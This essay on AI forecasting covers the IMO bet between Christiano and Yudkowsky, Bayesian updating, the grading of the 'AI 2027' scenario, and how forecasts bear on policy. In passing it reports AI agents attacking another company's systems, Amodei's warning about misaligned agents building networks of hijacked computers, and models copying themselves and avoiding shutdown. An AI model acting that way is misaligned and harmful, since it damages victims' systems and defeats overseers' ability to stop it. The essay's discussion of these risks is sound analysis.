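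The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*. The METR question remains open until 2030. The 2026 incident in which AI agents attacked another company's systems is closer to the demonstration the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, but the question also requires a system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

### The Olympiad bet

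Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, knew each other's views well after years of arguing about whether AI would transform the world suddenly or gradually. In late 2021, while looking for the crux of their disagreement, they found they could bet on how AI would perform at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano gave only a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem.

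In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result. According to *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools and no internet. Google DeepMind also announced gold. The bettors had little to argue about, because they already had a rule for that year's contest. Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records that a credible public announcement was enough if someone had built the AI before 15 July and it had answered enough questions fully correctly. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

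Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now be about 67 percent confident in Yudkowsky's judgement. If no AI had won gold, the same observer would have moved only to 52 percent in favour of Christiano. Even the move to 67 percent may be too large, because Christiano wrote that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully and that it would be reasonable not to update much.

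The bet was an even weaker test of whether change would be sudden or gradual. Christiano had said in advance that gold would raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, but that the change would be smaller if AI won in only some of the years and could not do the hardest problems. That is what happened in 2025, when the models solved five of the six problems and missed the last. He also explained why gold would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in fields where many people compete. Few people had invested in theorem proving, and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, so a jump there was compatible with smooth progress in fields where companies spend heavily.

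Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for a better bet. Christiano wanted a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but they found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days". Yudkowsky pointed out that a doubling of the world economy within some four-year period before the end was more likely on Christiano's view than on his, and Christiano was happy to bet on it. But Yudkowsky could win only once the end was too close for four years of fast growth to come first, which would leave him little time to use the money.

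### What a two-to-one result does

Suppose one person gives an intelligence explosion a 5 percent chance and another gives it 60 percent. Both then see evidence that is twice as likely if an explosion will happen as if it won't. This evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, so each person doubles their odds. The first person's odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, which is a 9.5 percent chance, and the second person's rise from 3:2 to 6:2, which is 75 percent.

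Both people have reasoned correctly and moved in the same direction, but the gap between them has grown from 55 to 65.5 percentage points. The table continues the example with more independent evidence of the same strength.

| Pieces of evidence | First person | Second person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% | 55 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 75% | 65.5 |
| 2 | 17% | 86% | 68 |
| 3 | 30% | 92% | 63 |
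| 4 | 46% | 96% | 50 |
| 5 | 63% | 98% | 35 |

The gap doesn't fall below its starting size until the fourth such result, and the first person doesn't think an explosion more likely than not until the fifth. To move from 0.12 percent to 20 percent, the sceptics in the institute's study would need a likelihood ratio of about 208, or nearly eight results as strong as the Olympiad bet, all pointing the same way.

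The table applies only if both people agree on how much weight to give the evidence. If they don't, learning more about a result won't help, because they disagree about what each theory predicts.

The two theories often predict much the same things for the next few years, in which case the ratio is close to 1. In a larger tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI but disagreed about the chance of extinction.

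The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good example. Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that people had for decades named this result as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week before the proof forecasters still expected it in 2035. He argued that the methods should carry over to anything that can definitely be tested, including making AI better at making AI. Someone who thinks AI excels only where a computer can check the answer would also have predicted fast progress in mathematics. The proof therefore counts heavily against people who expected AI progress to be slow everywhere, but it does much less to settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and those who think AI excels only at checkable work, which is about whether a computer can check AI research.

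### Grading "AI 2027"

A forecaster can make a theory easier to test by predicting what should happen month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors did this in "AI 2027", a scenario they published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all programming at a leading company in early 2027, speeds up AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Because the scenario starts in 2025 and includes figures for revenue, computing power and test scores, readers could begin checking it within months.

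In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own scenario. Overall, the quantities it measured had changed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario had put the start of the takeoff about 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, this would take about 32 months, which moves the start to late 2027 and superintelligence to about mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

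The scenario's errors went in both directions. It predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. It predicted that OpenAI would be earning $18 billion a year, and the real figure was about $20 billion. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which a wider group of forecasters made similar mistakes. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and predicted about half the revenue that AI companies actually earned.

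Whether progress matches a forecast can depend on which version of the forecast is used. METR's time horizon for programming tasks, measured at an 80 percent success rate, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasting group's own model, which is about on schedule. But the graph that the group published in April 2025 contained an error, and the time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, about a third slower than forecast.

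Many of the scenario's successes were also poor tests of its central idea. Its prediction that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and still useful to companies proved broadly right, but people who expected no intelligence explosion could have made the same prediction. The group conceded that one passage had been an easy prediction because it was already true when the scenario came out.

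By mid-2026 the group put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that this second grading left out some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slower than predicted. The two figures are therefore not strictly comparable, and part of the apparent catching up may come from the change in questions. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects and rush to acquire computing power by mid-2026, which the update recorded as a clear miss because the group saw no sign of it.

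The forecasters changed their dates as the evidence came in. The milestones in the table differ, so only rows with the same milestone can be compared. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| When | Whose forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| June 2025 | Eli Lifland, a co-author | AGI | about 2032 |
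| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2029 |
| Start of 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Autumn 2026 | AI Futures Project | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |

In the 2025 dates that FutureSearch collected, even Kokotajlo's median was a year later than the scenario. When the dates slipped further, Marcus announced that the forecast had failed. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he called the scenario fiction, not science, and complained that the White House had built policy around it. He added that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI was unlikely this decade.

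That agreement did not last. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder more than a year earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* links to the group's autumn update, whose title says the explosion will probably happen in 2027 after all. Larson complained about forecasters who only ever postpone. This group has moved its dates in both directions within two years and given reasons each time, which makes it easier to argue with, though a date that moves this much in eighteen months can't be very precise.

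In the scenario, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and one estimate is close to that figure. METR judged in a November report that progress at Anthropic in October was about twice as fast as before, and attributed roughly 80 percent of this to AI. The estimate is subjective and may not measure quite the same thing, but at the start of the year the group had listed this as an area where reality was behind the scenario.

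Other forecasters have taken up the method. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Situational Awareness* (2026), grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, in which he predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, so a reader who disagrees with a grade can at least see what the dispute is about.

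Even a scenario with specific dates can't resolve every disagreement on schedule. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project guessed that even at the end of that year it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

### Positions at the end of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 led at least one prominent commentator, Dwarkesh Patel, to shorten his forecast. Patel hosts a podcast on AI that has a large following in the industry. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* reports that in an essay published on 13 November, Patel put AI equal to the best human AI researchers a couple of years away at most, and possibly only months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, according to The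 Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

In an interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes films about mathematics, Patel recalled asking him three years earlier whether an AI that won Olympiad gold wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson had answered that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now called this wise and correct. The 2026 results are much stronger evidence than an Olympiad gold, but they still come from mathematics, where answers are easiest to check.

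This is the main objection of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and most tests of recursive self-improvement use checkable tasks. In their own first test, AI agents had to carry out open-ended research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers rejected the papers.

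They also argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on machines. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want to study how to make drug testing faster. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said that his framework applies unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He also denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

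Both Patel and Kapoor's group could therefore be right. AI might match the best researchers by 2028 while hospitals, courts and schools change no faster than before. The two sides disagree more directly about the research papers. Kapoor's group plans to repeat its test with each new generation of models. If Patel is right, reviewers should start accepting the papers within about two years. If reviewers are still rejecting them in 2029, this would count against his forecast. Acceptance would count against the claim that there is a chasm, but not against the claim that institutions change slowly.

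Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, is more cautious than Patel. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. If another forecaster gives the explosion a 60 percent chance, reaching 2029 without one would favour Erdil by 80 to 40, or two to one, the same strength of evidence as in the Olympiad bet. An explosion before then would favour the other forecaster by three to one. After two years of waiting, a reasonable person in either camp will probably still hold the same view.

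Investors also disagree, even though they lose money when they are wrong. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* reports that Aschenbrenner, who now runs a hedge fund, called the gap between AI laboratories and the markets the widest since ChatGPT. Anthropic's shares fell after the Riemann proof, but that doesn't necessarily mean investors dismissed the proof, since a company can make a great discovery and still be overpriced. Aschenbrenner thinks Anthropic's annual revenue rate could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, fifteen times the current rate. His own record should make both sides cautious, because he turned $100 million into $40 billion and then lost most of it.

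### Forecasts that change what happens

Unlike a prediction about an eclipse, a prediction about AI can affect the outcome, because it can reach the people who decide how fast to build AI. Vice President JD Vance read "AI 2027", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group that wrote it is now trying to make its own forecast false, with a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries.

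Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is in a similar position. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months misaligned AI agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he argued for slowing down because of this risk and AI's growing role in building its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If no such damage occurs by September 2027, Amodei can say that the precautions worked, and a critic can say that the danger never existed. In the institute's study, half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates similarly reasoned that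 warnings had made the catastrophe less likely.

Forecasts can also bring an event closer. Marcus objected that "AI 2027" amounted to marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors who believe AGI is near will give them more money to build it. The same document can serve as both a warning and a sales pitch, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast speeds up AGI or delays it.

One remedy is to forecast what will happen under a stated policy. Since mid-2026 the AI Futures Project has made its dates conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, and Aschenbrenner gives a second revenue figure, $420 billion, for a future with heavy restrictions. This is sensible, but forecasters can use such a condition to excuse a miss. If 2027 ends without an explosion, the AI Futures Project could say that AI had developed more slowly than was feasible, which would be convincing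 only if the slowdown were large enough to account for the miss. Forecasters at the project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, so that delay could not account for a miss of a year.

Outsiders also need to know whether a slowdown took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training or will see the new one. In October the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing, where false statements carry legal risk, so some delay probably did occur. But a forecaster subtracting the effect of such pauses has to take the company's word for their length.

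A slowdown required by law would be easier to measure. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If everyone obeyed, each round of improvement would take at least about two months. By Ord's theorem, that would rule out a finite-time singularity, though not very fast growth. People's concern about runaway growth would then be part of the reason such a singularity had become impossible.

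### Evidence that comes too late

The strongest evidence for an intelligence explosion would be the explosion itself, but anyone who wants to prevent or prepare for one needs clear evidence early enough to act on it. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that superintelligence would follow about a year after AI had taken over programming. Lifland's was two years. The European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from first proposal into force. On those figures, a government that waited until AI had taken over programming to start writing a law would finish after superintelligence arrived. Economic statistics would provide evidence even later, because they lag behind the technology.

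Waiting to regulate AI gives people time to learn more about its risks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes a dilemma: early rules may be badly designed and obstruct progress to prevent speculative dangers, while delay may mean living with a high risk. More research would help, but a mature understanding of the risks could easily take decades.

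People therefore have to decide using probabilities, which makes some of their disagreements matter less. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a loss of 100 units. Someone who gives the loss a 5 percent chance should pay up to 5 units for it, and someone who gives it 60 percent should pay up to 60. Both should buy it if it costs 3 units, but if it costs 20, only the second should, so they will also disagree about policy.

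A participant in the institute's study made the same point about a catastrophe that would kill 60 percent of humanity. The participant thought that a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance should lead to the same response, because both are far too high. Many sceptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. But this reasoning could justify protection against any imagined catastrophe, if it were bad enough. For example, a one in a billion chance of losing a billion units would justify spending one unit to prevent it. The argument is useful only when people have some reason for the probability they use and also count what they would lose by taking the precaution if the danger never came.

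Karnofsky proposes that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them. Many take an if-then form. For example, a company might promise that if a model proves able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, the company will stop training until it has better safeguards. A sceptic can accept such a promise because they expect never to have to act on it, and a believer gets a response planned in advance. The two can disagree about how likely the danger is, but they must agree on which sign would trigger the response and who will look for it. The sign must also come early enough to leave time for the response. If it were an AI as good as the best human researchers, and Kokotajlo were right about the speed of what follows, the company would have about a year, or less, to keep its promise.
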